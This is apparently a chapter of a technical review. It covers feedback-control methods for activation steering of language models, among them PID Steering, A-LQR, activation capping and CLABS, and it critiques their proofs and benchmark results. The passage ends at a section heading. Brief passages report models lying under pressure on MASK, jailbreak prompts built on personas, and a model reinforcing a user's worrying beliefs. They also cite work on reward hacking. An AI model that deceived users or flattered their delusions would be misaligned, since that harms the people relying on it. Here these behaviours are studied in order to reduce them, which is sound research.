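During generation, the program should log both the strength the controller requests and the strength it applies. If the request stays above the maximum while the behavior remains short of the setpoint, the limit is binding, and the controller should stop accumulating the integral to prevent windup. If the target behavior was still increasing at the maximum strength in the sweep, the quality budget is the obstacle, and the designer can lower the setpoint or try a gentler actuator. If the curve had already flattened, more strength would not help, and the designer needs another layer, vector or kind of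 intervention. If the behavior moves away from the setpoint as the strength rises, the response probably has the wrong sign for that prompt, and the program should switch the steering off.

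## Setting the correction from layer to layer

Steering often acts at many layers, and each layer transforms the pushes that came before it. A sweep doesn't account for this because it treats the intervention as a single push of fixed strength. Two methods do, by treating each layer as a time step and applying a new correction at each one. PID Steering, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses the three-term controller from the hand-worked loop. A-LQR, by Skifstad and colleagues, plans its corrections with an approximate model of the later layers. The two groups disagree about whether PID Steering is a feedback loop.

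### Steering vectors as proportional control

Nguyen and colleagues start with pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a harmless one and a toxic one. At layer $k$, the error for a pair is the activation for the desired prompt minus the activation for the undesired one. The average error over all pairs, $r(k)$, is the ordinary difference-in-means steering vector. Ordinary vector addition counts as proportional control because the correction it adds, $K_p\,r(k)$, is proportional to the average error.

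There are two ways to compute $r(k)$. The simpler one measures it at every layer of the unsteered model. The sequential one, which Nguyen and colleagues take from an earlier method called Mean-AcT, works layer by layer. It steers the training prompts at layer 1, runs them to layer 2, measures the difference that remains there, and uses it to steer layer 2. Each new vector therefore reflects the earlier corrections.

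PID Steering works with either version and adds an integral and a derivative term:

$$u(k) = K_p\,r(k) + K_i\,s(k) + K_d\,d(k)$$

Here $s(k)$ is the sum of $r$ over all earlier layers, and $d(k) = r(k) - r(k-1)$ is the change since the previous layer.

To predict how the error changes with depth, Nguyen and colleagues approximate each layer by its Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output number per small change in each input number. The average error then follows

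$$r(k+1) = A(k)\,r(k) - A(k)\,u(k) + w(k)$$

where $A(k)$ is the average Jacobian over the desired prompts. The disturbance $w(k)$ arises because prompt pairs differ in both their errors and their Jacobians, so the averages don't fully describe what happens to the pairs. It also contains whatever the straight-line approximation misses.

Suppose an activation were a single number, with $A = 0.9$ and $w = 0.1$ at every layer and a starting error of 1. With $K_p = 0.5$ and no other terms, each layer multiplies the error by 0.45 and adds 0.1, so the error settles at 0.18. With $K_p = 1$, the correction removes all the error carried over from the previous layer, but each layer still adds 0.1. Adding an integral gain of 0.1 to the first controller removes the remaining error, with some overshoot. The error changes sign at the fourth layer, reaches −0.11 at the seventh and shrinks to −0.02 by the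 fifteenth.

### What the proofs establish

Nguyen and colleagues prove that proportional steering keeps the average error bounded if $M\,|1-K_p| < 1$, where $M$ is the most that any average Jacobian can stretch a vector. If $A$ and $w$ stop changing with depth, the error settles at

$$r^* = \bigl(I - (1-K_p)A\bigr)^{-1} w$$

which is zero only when there is no disturbance.

This condition allows a narrow range of gains. For Gemma-2-2B, Nguyen and colleagues report that with $K_p = 1$ the integral gain must stay below 0.1355. That implies an $M$ of about 7.4, so the guarantee for proportional steering covers only values of $K_p$ between about 0.86 and 1.14. The condition is a worst-case bound, and steering can work outside it. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, steering lowered toxicity even with $K_p = 0$.

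With the integral term, the paper claims stability whenever $M\,|1-K_p| + M K_i < 1$, but the printed proof has a sign error. The proof bounds the error and its running total by a simpler system. The constant term in that system's characteristic equation should be $q - MK_i$, where $q$ bounds $M\,|1-K_p|$, but the proof has $q + MK_i$. With the correct sign, one root is greater than 1 for any positive integral gain, so the bound grows with depth and does not establish stability.

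The claim can also be false. If $A$ is −0.9 instead of 0.9 in the one-number example, the left side of the condition is still 0.54, but the error grows by about 6% per layer because the integral term pushes the wrong way. In one dimension, the condition guarantees stability when $A$ is constant and positive. Nguyen and colleagues report that real layers respond with the right sign along the direction of the initial error, which makes this failure less likely in practice. Their stability result for the full PID controller assumes the loop is already stable without the derivative term, so it has the same gap.

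Even a corrected proof would apply only loosely to a real model. The integral term completely removes the reachable part of the disturbance only if $A$ and $w$ settle to constant values over the layers. But every layer has its own weights, and a model such as Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers.

According to another theorem, the derivative term reduces the first overshoot. The proof compares one step of controllers with and without this term, starting from the same error and accumulated integral. Since the error is falling, the derivative term weakens the correction and lowers the peak. But two controllers that ran separately from the first layer would already be in different states by then. The supporting argument also assumes a small derivative gain and little or no disturbance.

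Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the theory on a randomly initialized Llama-style network with 150 layers and on the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They plot the dot product of the average error at each layer with the initial error. Under proportional control, the curve falls and then levels off above zero. With the integral term, it drops far below zero before rising again, and the derivative term makes this dip smaller. These curves match the theory, but error in other directions could remain even when the dot product is near zero.

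### Feedback during calibration

All of these results concern $r(k)$, an average over training prompts. Once Nguyen and colleagues have computed it, they can also compute every $u(k)$. When a user's prompt arrives, the program adds the stored vectors without adjusting them to the current activations.

Suppose two prompts need pushes of 0.2 and 1.8 at some layer. The average is 1, so a controller with $K_p = 1$ adds 1 to both. The first ends up 0.8 too high and the second 0.8 too low, although the average error is zero. An appendix by Nguyen and colleagues contains the general version. Under proportional control, the steered activation for prompt pair $i$ misses its target by

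$$\delta_i(k) = (K_p - 1)\,r(k) - \tilde e_i(k)$$

where $\tilde e_i(k)$ is how far that pair's error differs from the average. Choosing $K_p = 1$ removes the first term and leaves the second untouched.

This is the source of the dispute mentioned earlier, in which Nguyen and colleagues describe a "closed-loop design" in their conference abstract, while Skifstad and colleagues regard the method as effectively open loop. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which adapts PID Steering to music generation, also separates the two cases. It calls the layer-by-layer version "spatial" and describes another version, which measures features at each generation step, as closed loop.

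Skifstad and colleagues are right about deployment. Sequential calibration contains a feedback loop, because each vector depends on a measurement taken after earlier corrections, but the loop controls the average training prompt and ends before the user's prompt arrives. The simpler version has no loop even during calibration, since steering one layer doesn't change the vector measured at the next. Nguyen and colleagues also count directional ablation as proportional control, although it responds to the current activation.

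The feedback account still helps explain how to compute good fixed vectors. If every layer adds a similar error, proportional steering keeps leaving some of it uncorrected, and a sum over earlier layers can compensate. The account also explains why measuring after earlier corrections can help. In the toxicity tests by Nguyen and colleagues, sequential calibration lowered Mean-AcT's rate of toxic text from 1.12% to 0.68% on Gemma-2-2B and from 1.78% to 1.21% on Llama-3-8B. For Linear-AcT, a related method, the rate rose from 0.95% to 1.00% on Gemma and fell from 1.87% to 1.68% on Llama.

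The integral's contribution is harder to judge because it also makes the push larger. On Gemma-2-2B, toxicity dropped sharply as Nguyen and colleagues raised $K_i$ from 0 to 0.05, then leveled off. If $r$ kept the same size and direction, $K_i = 0.05$ would add another $r$ after 20 layers, doubling the push of a controller with $K_p = 1$. Comparing the controller with a fixed vector of the same total strength at each layer would show how much of the improvement comes from the integral's shape across layers.

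### Planning with a model of the later layers

A-LQR adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method for choosing corrections in a system with known linear behavior. Skifstad and colleagues linearize each layer around the average activations for desired prompts. Let $\delta z_k$ be the deviation from this reference path at layer $k$, and $u_k$ the correction added to the layer's output:

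$$\delta z_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k$$

If the penalties are the same in every direction, the regulator minimizes the total cost

$$J = Q_T\,\|\delta z_T\|^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\bigl(Q\,\|\delta z_k\|^2 + R\,\|u_k\|^2\bigr)$$

A larger $Q$ makes deviations more expensive, and a larger $R$ makes corrections more expensive. $Q_T$ is the penalty at the last layer.

The Riccati recursion solves this problem backward from the last layer. It keeps track of $S_k$, the future cost of a deviation at layer $k$ if every later correction is the best possible. When activations are single numbers, it becomes

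$$K_k = \frac{A_k S_{k+1}}{S_{k+1}+R}, \qquad S_k = Q + \frac{A_k^2\,R\,S_{k+1}}{S_{k+1}+R}$$

with $S_T = Q_T$, and the best correction is $-K_k\,\delta z_k$. For example, let $A = 1$, $Q = Q_T = 1$ and $R = 4$. Working backward, the gains are 0.20, 0.31 and 0.36. Earlier layers get larger gains because removing a deviation early avoids its cost at all the layers that follow. If $A$ is 0.5, deviations fade without help, and the gains are only 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12. PID control has no such model of what later layers will do with a push.

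For real activations, $A_k$ and $K_k$ are square matrices with thousands of rows. Skifstad and colleagues compute them once and reuse them for every prompt and token.

### One live number per layer

In A-LQR, the reading of the current activation $z_k$ is the dot product $v_k^\top z_k$, where $v_k$ is a difference-in-means vector scaled to length one. The target for this reading, called the setpoint, is $\beta_k^* = \lambda\mu_k$, where $\mu_k$ is the vector's length before scaling and $\lambda$ is a strength that the designer chooses. Multiplying by $\mu_k$ adjusts the setpoint to each layer, since activations differ in size across layers.

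The error is $\alpha_k = \beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k$, and the smallest change that would remove it is $\alpha_k v_k$. A-LQR therefore treats $z_k + \alpha_k v_k$ as the target state, which makes the deviation from it $\delta z_k = -\alpha_k v_k$. Putting this into the regulator's rule $u_k = -K_k\,\delta z_k$ gives

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k$$

Only the part in parentheses, a single number, depends on the current run, since $K_k v_k$ is a fixed vector. Suppose that $v = (1, 0)$, $Kv = (0.6, 0.2)$, the reading is 0.2 and the setpoint is 1. The error is 0.8, so the correction is (0.48, 0.16). For a prompt where the reading is already 0.9, the correction is only (0.06, 0.02).

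This is feedback, because the reading comes from the current activation and includes the effects of earlier corrections. But the controller can't distinguish two different activations with the same reading. The correction always lies along the fixed vector $Kv$, and the reading sets only its size and sign.

With this formula, a program could save memory for a single concept by storing $K_k v_k$, which is 4,096 numbers per layer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, instead of the matrix $K_k$, which is about 16.8 million. Skifstad and colleagues store the matrices, which add about 2.0 GB to the model's 9.6 GB. In their timing tests, Llama-3-8B generated 47.3 tokens per second without steering, 33.9 with A-LQR and 47.6 with plain vector addition.

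The setpoint is measured from zero instead of from either group's average, so it can fall below both. Suppose undesired prompts average 3 and desired ones average 5. Then $\mu$, the difference, is 2, and $\lambda = 1$ sets the target at 2. A designer should check the setpoint against both averages. The controller also corrects in both directions, so it weakens a desired feature that measures above the setpoint. If excess does no harm, setting negative errors to zero would prevent this.

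Even a well-placed setpoint doesn't determine how often a behavior appears. Skifstad and colleagues steered stories toward football and church at the same time, using the same $\lambda$ for both. At $\lambda = 1.5$, 81% of the stories were about football and 27% about church. At $\lambda = 2.5$, those figures were 90% and 62%. The reading also has the weakness described earlier for probes that share a direction with the steering vector.

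### How far the layers are linear

Reusing one set of gains makes sense only if a layer responds similarly to different prompts. Skifstad and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B by computing 50 Jacobians at each layer and comparing their strongest output directions on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, it was more even across layers and about 0.5 in the middle. The other models they tested showed the same pattern.

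The score compares the output directions of two Jacobians and their strengths, but not the input directions that produce them, which a controller also needs. For example, if one matrix turns a change in the first input number into a change in the first output number, and another turns a change in the second input number into that same output change, the score would be 1 even though the matrices respond to different inputs. High similarity is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same correction will have the same effect on every prompt.

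*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) ran a more direct test, comparing predicted and actual layer responses for 46 randomly chosen Jacobians. The errors were around 5% for small perturbations. Each prediction used the Jacobian at the activation being perturbed, whereas A-LQR reuses Jacobians from an average path. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) instead fits a small linear model around each prompt to predict how strongly a push at each layer will change the final reading. The paper checked the resulting steering schedules in the full transformer.

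Such predictions are useful even without feedback. Suppose one unit of push changes the final reading by 0.2 at one layer and by 0.6 at another. To change the reading by 1, the pushes with the smallest sum of squares are 0.5 units at the first layer and 1.5 at the second. Using only the more responsive layer would take 1.67 units. A program could compute this schedule from the linear model and then apply it in open loop.

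### The error bound and what it omits

Skifstad and colleagues also derive a limit on the deviation from the reference path:

$$D_k \le G_{k,1}\,D_1 + \sum_{i<k} G_{k,i+1}\left(E_i + \tfrac{1}{2}L_i D_i^2\right)$$

Here $D_k$ is the size of the deviation at layer $k$, and $G_{k,j}$ is the largest factor by which the controlled layers between $j$ and $k$ can stretch a deviation. The term $E_i$ appears because an average of real activations isn't a path the model would follow, and $L_i$ measures how strongly layer $i$ curves. If each layer halves the incoming deviation and adds at most 0.1, the deviation eventually stays below 0.2. If the controlled layers don't shrink deviations, the upper limit on the deviation can grow with depth.

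The bound assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation, so that each layer acts like $A_k - K_k$. A-LQR responds only to the part along $v_k$, so the correct matrix is $A_k - K_k v_k v_k^\top$. Deviations perpendicular to $v_k$ pass through as they would in the unsteered model. The bound on the reading also assumes that the reference path is already at the setpoint. With $\lambda = 1$, this requires the average reading on undesired prompts to be exactly zero.

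In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the measured deviations stayed within the bound at every layer. Skifstad and colleagues estimated the curvature constants from sampled runs, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for unseen prompts. With unusual inputs, such as Japanese text steered along a reference path for code, the bound became looser but tracking remained stable. The bound applies to one forward pass and doesn't cover later tokens or the meaning of the text.

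### Toxicity results

Nguyen and colleagues tested PID-AcT, a version of PID Steering that uses sequential calibration, on 1,000 prompts that can lead a model to write toxic text, and used a classifier to rate the continuations. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama-3-8B. Sequential Mean-AcT, which lacks the integral and derivative terms, lowered it to 0.68% and 1.21%. On Gemma, the two methods differ by about two texts in a thousand, and the reported variation between runs was 0.21 percentage points for each method.

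Skifstad and colleagues ran a similar test with five rounds of 1,000 prompts. They added S-PID, a PID controller that uses the same live readings and setpoints as A-LQR. The table gives the toxic share, with perplexity in parentheses. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and a large rise often means the text has become less natural.

| Method | Correction | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
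|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 4.16% (8.95) | 5.14% (6.74) | 3.26% (8.30) |
| Vector addition | Fixed | 1.10% (11.42) | 0.56% (12.56) | 0.16% (10.81) |
| Mean-AcT | Fixed | 0.50% (8.70) | 0.72% (7.92) | 3.64% (10.03) |
| PID-AcT | Fixed | 0.86% (8.20) | 0.70% (7.59) | 3.52% (8.99) |
| S-PID | Live | 0.80% (11.68) | 0.66% (8.10) | 0.60% (8.17) |
| A-LQR | Live | 0.18% (12.26) | 0.12% (8.35) | 0.12% (9.01) |

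PID-AcT's advantage over Mean-AcT did not carry over to these runs. Mean-AcT did better on Gemma-2-2B, the two were almost equal on Llama-3-8B, and neither reduced toxicity on Qwen-2.5-14B. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method and don't explain the failure on Qwen.

A-LQR had the lowest toxicity on all three models, but on Gemma-2-2B it also had the highest perplexity. Its toxicity there was 0.18%, against 0.50% for Mean-AcT, a difference of about three texts in a thousand, while its perplexity was 3.56 higher. On Qwen-2.5-3B, Mean-AcT had lower toxicity than A-LQR, 0.04% against 0.12%, and both had a high perplexity of about 23. A-LQR's advantage is clearer on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, where perplexity rose much less. On Llama-3.1-70B, A-LQR lowered toxicity from 5.64% to 1.12% with little change in perplexity, while S-PID lowered it to 2.32%.

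Fixed steering can also reach low toxicity, but it lowers the model's general knowledge score more. Vector addition reduced toxicity to 0.16% on Qwen-2.5-14B, almost the same as A-LQR. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 79.4% to 61.2% with vector addition and to 78.5% with A-LQR.

### The same setpoint with different pushes

S-PID and A-LQR share a setpoint formula, but the same $\lambda$ doesn't give the same amount of steering. A-LQR penalizes large corrections, so it may leave the reading further from the setpoint. Skifstad and colleagues compared the methods at several values of $\lambda$ on highly toxic prompts. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, which continued 39.7% of these prompts with toxic text when unsteered. Dist-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are unique, and it was 0.69 without steering.

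| $\lambda$ | S-PID toxic share | S-PID Dist-2 | A-LQR toxic share | A-LQR Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 0.72 | 19.2% | 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 2.7% | 0.54 | 13.2% | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.27 | 7.6% | 0.61 |
| 2.0 | 0.3% | 0.19 | 3.7% | 0.58 |
| 2.5 | Not reported | Not reported | 1.3% | 0.55 |

At equal $\lambda$, S-PID always has less toxicity, but its text becomes highly repetitive when $\lambda$ is 1.5 or higher. It is fairer to compare the methods at settings that give similar results. A-LQR at 2.5 is better on both toxicity and Dist-2 than S-PID at 1.0. On Gemma-2-2B, S-PID is better on both: at 1.5 it has 0.4% toxicity and a Dist-2 of 0.58, while A-LQR at 2.5 has 1.0% and 0.56. Planning with a model of the layers therefore gives a better trade-off on some language models but not others, at least by these two measures.

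Dist-2 is also a limited measure of quality because it detects repetition but not nonsense. In the main toxicity test on Qwen-2.5-3B, S-PID had a Dist-2 of 0.84, well above the unsteered model's 0.67, but a perplexity of 376. Designers comparing controllers need both measures, and preferably human ratings.

### Truthfulness and its cost

Skifstad and colleagues also steered models toward truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by giving noncommittal answers. The table gives this score, followed by the MMLU score.

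| Model | No steering | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 / 51.9 | 58.3 / 50.8 | 67.8 / 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 / 64.7 | 63.0 / 64.4 | 63.6 / 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 / 78.8 | 61.5 / 75.9 | 76.3 / 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 / 82.8 | 78.5 / 79.2 | 84.7 / 75.4 |

A-LQR improved truthfulness on every model. The gains were largest on the two Qwen models, but their MMLU scores also fell by more than seven points. ODESteer, another steering method in the comparison, achieved most of the gain on Qwen-2.5-14B without this loss, scoring 71.6 on truthfulness and 78.1 on MMLU. Skifstad and colleagues reused the penalties $Q$ and $R$ that had worked best for toxicity, so tuning them separately for truthfulness might reduce the loss.

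Part of the gain may be specific to the benchmark, because the steering vectors were built from TruthfulQA's own multiple-choice version. The PID-AcT results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B are unreliable. The paper lists identical PID-AcT scores for both models, and Linear-AcT's scores also repeat across them, which suggests a copying error. On Qwen-2.5-14B, where the scores are not repeated, PID-AcT scored 53.3, almost the same as the unsteered model.

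### What the comparisons say about live feedback

The conference abstract for A-LQR criticizes earlier methods for ignoring how steering affects later layers and for lacking live feedback. A-LQR changes both, so its advantage over fixed vectors can't be attributed to either change alone. The same limitation applies to a follow-up on robot models, *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026). It reports that a closed-loop version of LQR helps avoid oversteering where plain vector addition is less reliable, but the two methods also differ in how they plan. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reduces the computation needed for planning by compressing the activations first, and reuses its feedback gains across prompts.

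S-PID and PID-AcT provide a closer comparison, since both use PID control and only S-PID reads the current activation. S-PID had lower toxicity on five of the six models for which Skifstad and colleagues report both, but the difference was less than 0.1 percentage points on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. On Llama-3.2-1B, S-PID's perplexity rose from 8.9 to 192, so its low toxicity there is little evidence in its favor. The best evidence for live feedback comes from the larger models. S-PID's toxicity was 0.20% on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.96% for PID-AcT, and 0.60% on Qwen-2.5-14B, compared with 3.52%, with no large rise in perplexity. But the two methods also use different setpoints and gains, and nobody matched the total size of their changes to the activations.

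A cleaner experiment would run A-LQR on a set of training prompts and average the corrections at each layer. Applying these averages to new prompts as fixed vectors would keep the planned directions and the average strength but remove the response to the current prompt. If A-LQR still did better than the fixed vectors at the same perplexity, the improvement would come from adjusting the correction to the current prompt.

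## Setting the correction from token to token

A-LQR measures the current activation at every layer, but it keeps no record from one token to the next. A controller that updates from token to token gets hundreds of steps, compared with a few dozen across layers. It can also respond to the words the sampler picked and use measurements from recent tokens. Memory makes a controller harder to tune, so it is justified only if the controller does better than a rule that uses only the current token.

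### Rules without memory

The simplest token rules compare a reading of the current activation with a threshold and do nothing if the reading is high enough. The two methods of Herbster and colleagues work this way. When a token's reading is below the threshold, projection moves it to a fixed target, while mirroring reflects it across the threshold.

The boundary comes from a logistic regression classifier, which for honesty steering separates honest from dishonest responses. The target is the average honest reading plus a chosen number of standard deviations. The classifier learns from averages over whole responses, but the program applies the boundary to single tokens, so Herbster and colleagues checked that single tokens also separate into two groups along the same direction.

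The rules still worked in situations unlike the training examples. On MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure, projection raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and mirroring raised it to 75.5%. Another version of the model had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Using a vector taken from the original model, projection raised this version's score from 46.2% to 79.4%, and mirroring raised it to 74.6%. In a social deduction game, steering only the two impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with projection and 80% with mirroring. These tests compare the threshold rules with no steering, so they don't show that the rules work better than a fixed vector.

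### Activation capping

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use an even simpler rule, which they call activation capping. They study how chat models slip out of their usual assistant persona. Their axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average when it plays other characters. If $v$ is this direction, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the threshold, the rule is

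$$h \leftarrow h + \max(0,\ \tau - v^\top h)\,v$$

With $\tau = 2$, readings of −2, 1.9 and 3 become 2, 2 and 3. Despite its name, the rule sets a floor. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) distinguishes a cap, which limits something unwanted that is already present, from a floor, which adds something that is missing. The rule is also a special case of both earlier methods, equivalent to projection with the target at the threshold and to mirroring at half strength ($\alpha = 0.5$). Like mirroring, it has no jump at the threshold.

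Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 sampled responses. This threshold is close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so the rule probably changes many harmless tokens too. Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence did not fall. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well capping works. They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Qwen had told a user with worried relatives that the user was "touching the edges of something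 real". With capping, it answered more cautiously. The replays kept the user's original messages, so they don't show how a person would have reacted to the new answers.

### When a clamp is enough

This kind of clamp is unusually easy to control. Adding $\delta v$ changes the reading at that layer by exactly $\delta$, and the program measures and corrects the reading in the same pass. Because the response is known and immediate, one correction removes the whole error without overshooting, so the controller doesn't need an integral term.

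The clamp sets only the reading, so the behavior still has to be measured separately. The clamp is also poorly suited to a signal that comes from the finished text, because a correction's effect on the text is uncertain and delayed.

Memory is also less useful when departures from the target don't build up. Lu and colleagues tested this across conversation turns by predicting the model's position on the axis from the latest user message. The message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change since the previous answer. Position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written, which suits a rule that reacts to the current state. However, user messages depend on the conversation so far, and drift within a single answer may behave differently.

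The threshold has to suit the kind of text being generated. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If ordinary answers in some language have readings below the English threshold, the clamp pushes all of them. To check for this, the paper takes the average ordinary activation in each language, computes its reading at each capped layer and subtracts the threshold. A designer could easily run the same check for code, poetry or any other text the system will handle.

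### How CLABS decides which tokens to steer

Eshraghi and colleagues instead keep the size of the correction fixed and choose which tokens receive it, given a budget such as half of all tokens. Their memoryless rule, CFP (Contrastive Feature Projection), steers a token if its reading falls below a threshold, which they set so that the rule uses up the budget.

CLABS (Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering) adds a memory of recent tokens. At each token, it goes through five steps:

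1. It takes the dot product of the activation with the steering direction, oriented so that higher means closer to the wanted behavior. It subtracts the average reading and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a standardized score $\hat s_t$.
2. It computes the error $e_t = s^* - \hat s_t$, where $s^*$ is the setpoint.
3. It updates a leaky average of the error, $\bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta\,e_t$.
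4. It computes a steering probability, $p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$, and clips it to the range from 0 to 1.
5. It flips a weighted coin. With probability $p_t$ it adds the steering vector at full strength, and otherwise it adds nothing.

With the coin, a push of fixed size can approximate a graded correction, much as a heater that is either on or off can hold a room at a moderate temperature. In the experiments, the setpoint was 0.75, $\kappa_p$ was 1, and $\kappa_i$ and $\beta$ were both 0.2. With these values, the average covers roughly the last five tokens.

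Suppose $p_0$ is 0.1 and a token scores 0.25, so the error is 0.5. If the average starts at zero, it rises to 0.1, and the steering probability is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.62. If the error stays at 0.5, the average approaches 0.5 and the probability approaches 0.70. The average makes only a small difference at these settings. A lasting error adds 1.2 times its value to the probability, and an error that flips sign at every token adds 1.02 times its value.

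CLABS measures the activation at the layer it steers, before it applies the steering. Earlier steering can therefore affect later measurements only through the tokens it helped select, so the probe does not measure the steering itself.

### The linear model and the remaining offset

To study stability, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that the score follows a simple rule:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \phi\,\hat s_t + (1-\phi)\,s_0 + g\,m_t + \eta_t$$

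Here $\phi$ is the share of the score that carries over to the next token, $s_0$ is the level without steering, $g$ is the response to one steered token, $m_t$ is 1 if the program steers and 0 if it doesn't, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. This is the same loop as the one worked by hand earlier, except that the push is either on or off instead of graded.

The loop is stable if

$$0 \le a < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le g\kappa_i < \frac{(2-\beta)(1+a)}{\beta}, \qquad a = \phi - g\kappa_p$$

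The first part keeps the proportional term from flipping the sign of the error. The second limits the memory term, and a longer memory raises the limit. With the numbers from the hand-worked loop, $\phi = 0.8$ and $g = 0.5$, the CLABS gains give $a = 0.3$ and $g\kappa_i = 0.1$, far below the limit of 11.7. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If $g$ were 1, $a$ would be −0.2 and the condition would fail, but the linear loop would still be stable.

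Once the loop settles, an average error remains:

$$e_{ss} = \frac{(1-\phi)(s^* - s_0) - g\,p_0}{1 - \phi + g(\kappa_p + \kappa_i)}$$

With $s_0 = 0$ and $p_0 = 0$, the error is 0.21 without the memory term and 0.19 with it. The formula shows why a leaky integral can't remove the offset. After the loop settles, the leaky average equals the error, so the memory term acts like a little extra proportional gain. If the error went to zero, the average would decay to zero too, and the memory term would stop contributing to the correction.

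The bias $p_0$ can cancel the offset, but only under known conditions. In this example, steering 30% of tokens holds the score at 0.75, so a bias of 0.3 leaves no error. In the experiments, however, Eshraghi and colleagues tuned the bias to meet a fixed budget, which cancels almost all of the setpoint's effect. Apart from a brief start-up effect, raising the setpoint by 0.1 changes the steering probability exactly as much as raising the bias by 0.12. In the linear model, the budget alone determines the average score, which is 0.25 if the program steers 10% of tokens and 1.25 if it steers half.

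The linear model can show that CLABS is stable, but it can't explain why CLABS would beat a random choice of the same number of tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues make the same point. If every push had the same effect, any choice of that many tokens would give the same average. The benefit has to come from pushes working better on some tokens than on others.

The stability proof has two other gaps. It assumes that the clipping in step 4 never takes effect, but with $\kappa_p = 1$, the probability goes from 0 to 1 over a range of errors less than one standard deviation wide. If scores during generation are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, clipping would affect about 60% of tokens or more, and CLABS would behave much like a threshold rule for most of the text. The appendix also doesn't estimate $\phi$ or $g$ from data, so we can't tell whether the chosen gains satisfy the condition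 in a real model.

### Equal budgets, different tokens

The experiments are the closest so far to a fair test of feedback. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity or toward fear or sadness. For each model and behavior, every method used the same vector, layer and strength, and differed only in how it picked which tokens to steer. The researchers tuned each method to the budget on separate prompts, with steering on because each push changes the readings used to decide later pushes. On the test prompts, the share of steered tokens stayed within 0.04 of the budget.

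At the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS shifted behavior two to three times as much as random choice or rules based on the model's uncertainty, and CLABS did best. With a budget of about half the tokens, CLABS achieved 89 to 92% of the effect of full steering on the two emotions. As the budget grew, the differences between the methods shrank, and the memoryless CFP did about as well as CLABS.

The effect on quality is clearest in a test where Gemma answered ordinary instructions while the program steered it away from toxicity. The last column shows how often GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one.

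| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half, where the model was most uncertain | 28.1 | 54.0% |
| Half, chosen at random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |

Choosing tokens well avoided most of the loss of fluency, but some kinds of steering still made answers worse. When the researchers steered half of Gemma's tokens toward fear, the judge preferred the CLABS answers in only 44.6% of cases and the CFP answers in 46.9%, since a fearful tone can make an answer less useful.

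A second test took CLABS apart. It used toxic prompts, shorter continuations and a budget of half the tokens.

| Rule for the steering probability | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Leaky average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Feedback had twice the effect of a constant probability and produced more fluent text. Reacting to the current token accounts for 0.09 of the 0.12 gain. Memory adds the other 0.03, which is not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.02 across the three random seeds. The results are therefore good evidence for measuring at every token, but weaker evidence for remembering past measurements.

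Methods that steer the same number of tokens can still differ in how much they steer. After each push, the program rescales the activation to its original length and limits its reading along the steering vector to between 0 and 40. On Gemma, steering away from toxicity subtracts 35. Ignoring the rescaling, a token with a toxic reading of 30 moves by 30, while a token at 5 moves by only 5 before it reaches the limit of 0. CFP and CLABS favor tokens that are far from the target, so they may also have made larger pushes. This difference matters less on Llama, where the strengths were 4 or less.

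The comparison also omits two simple open-loop baselines. One would steer every token at half strength, and the other would apply all the steering to the first tokens of the answer, which Zhu and Zhu found is often enough to control the rest. Random selection applies some of the steering to tokens that don't matter, so it is easier to beat than a good fixed schedule.

### When the answer can no longer change

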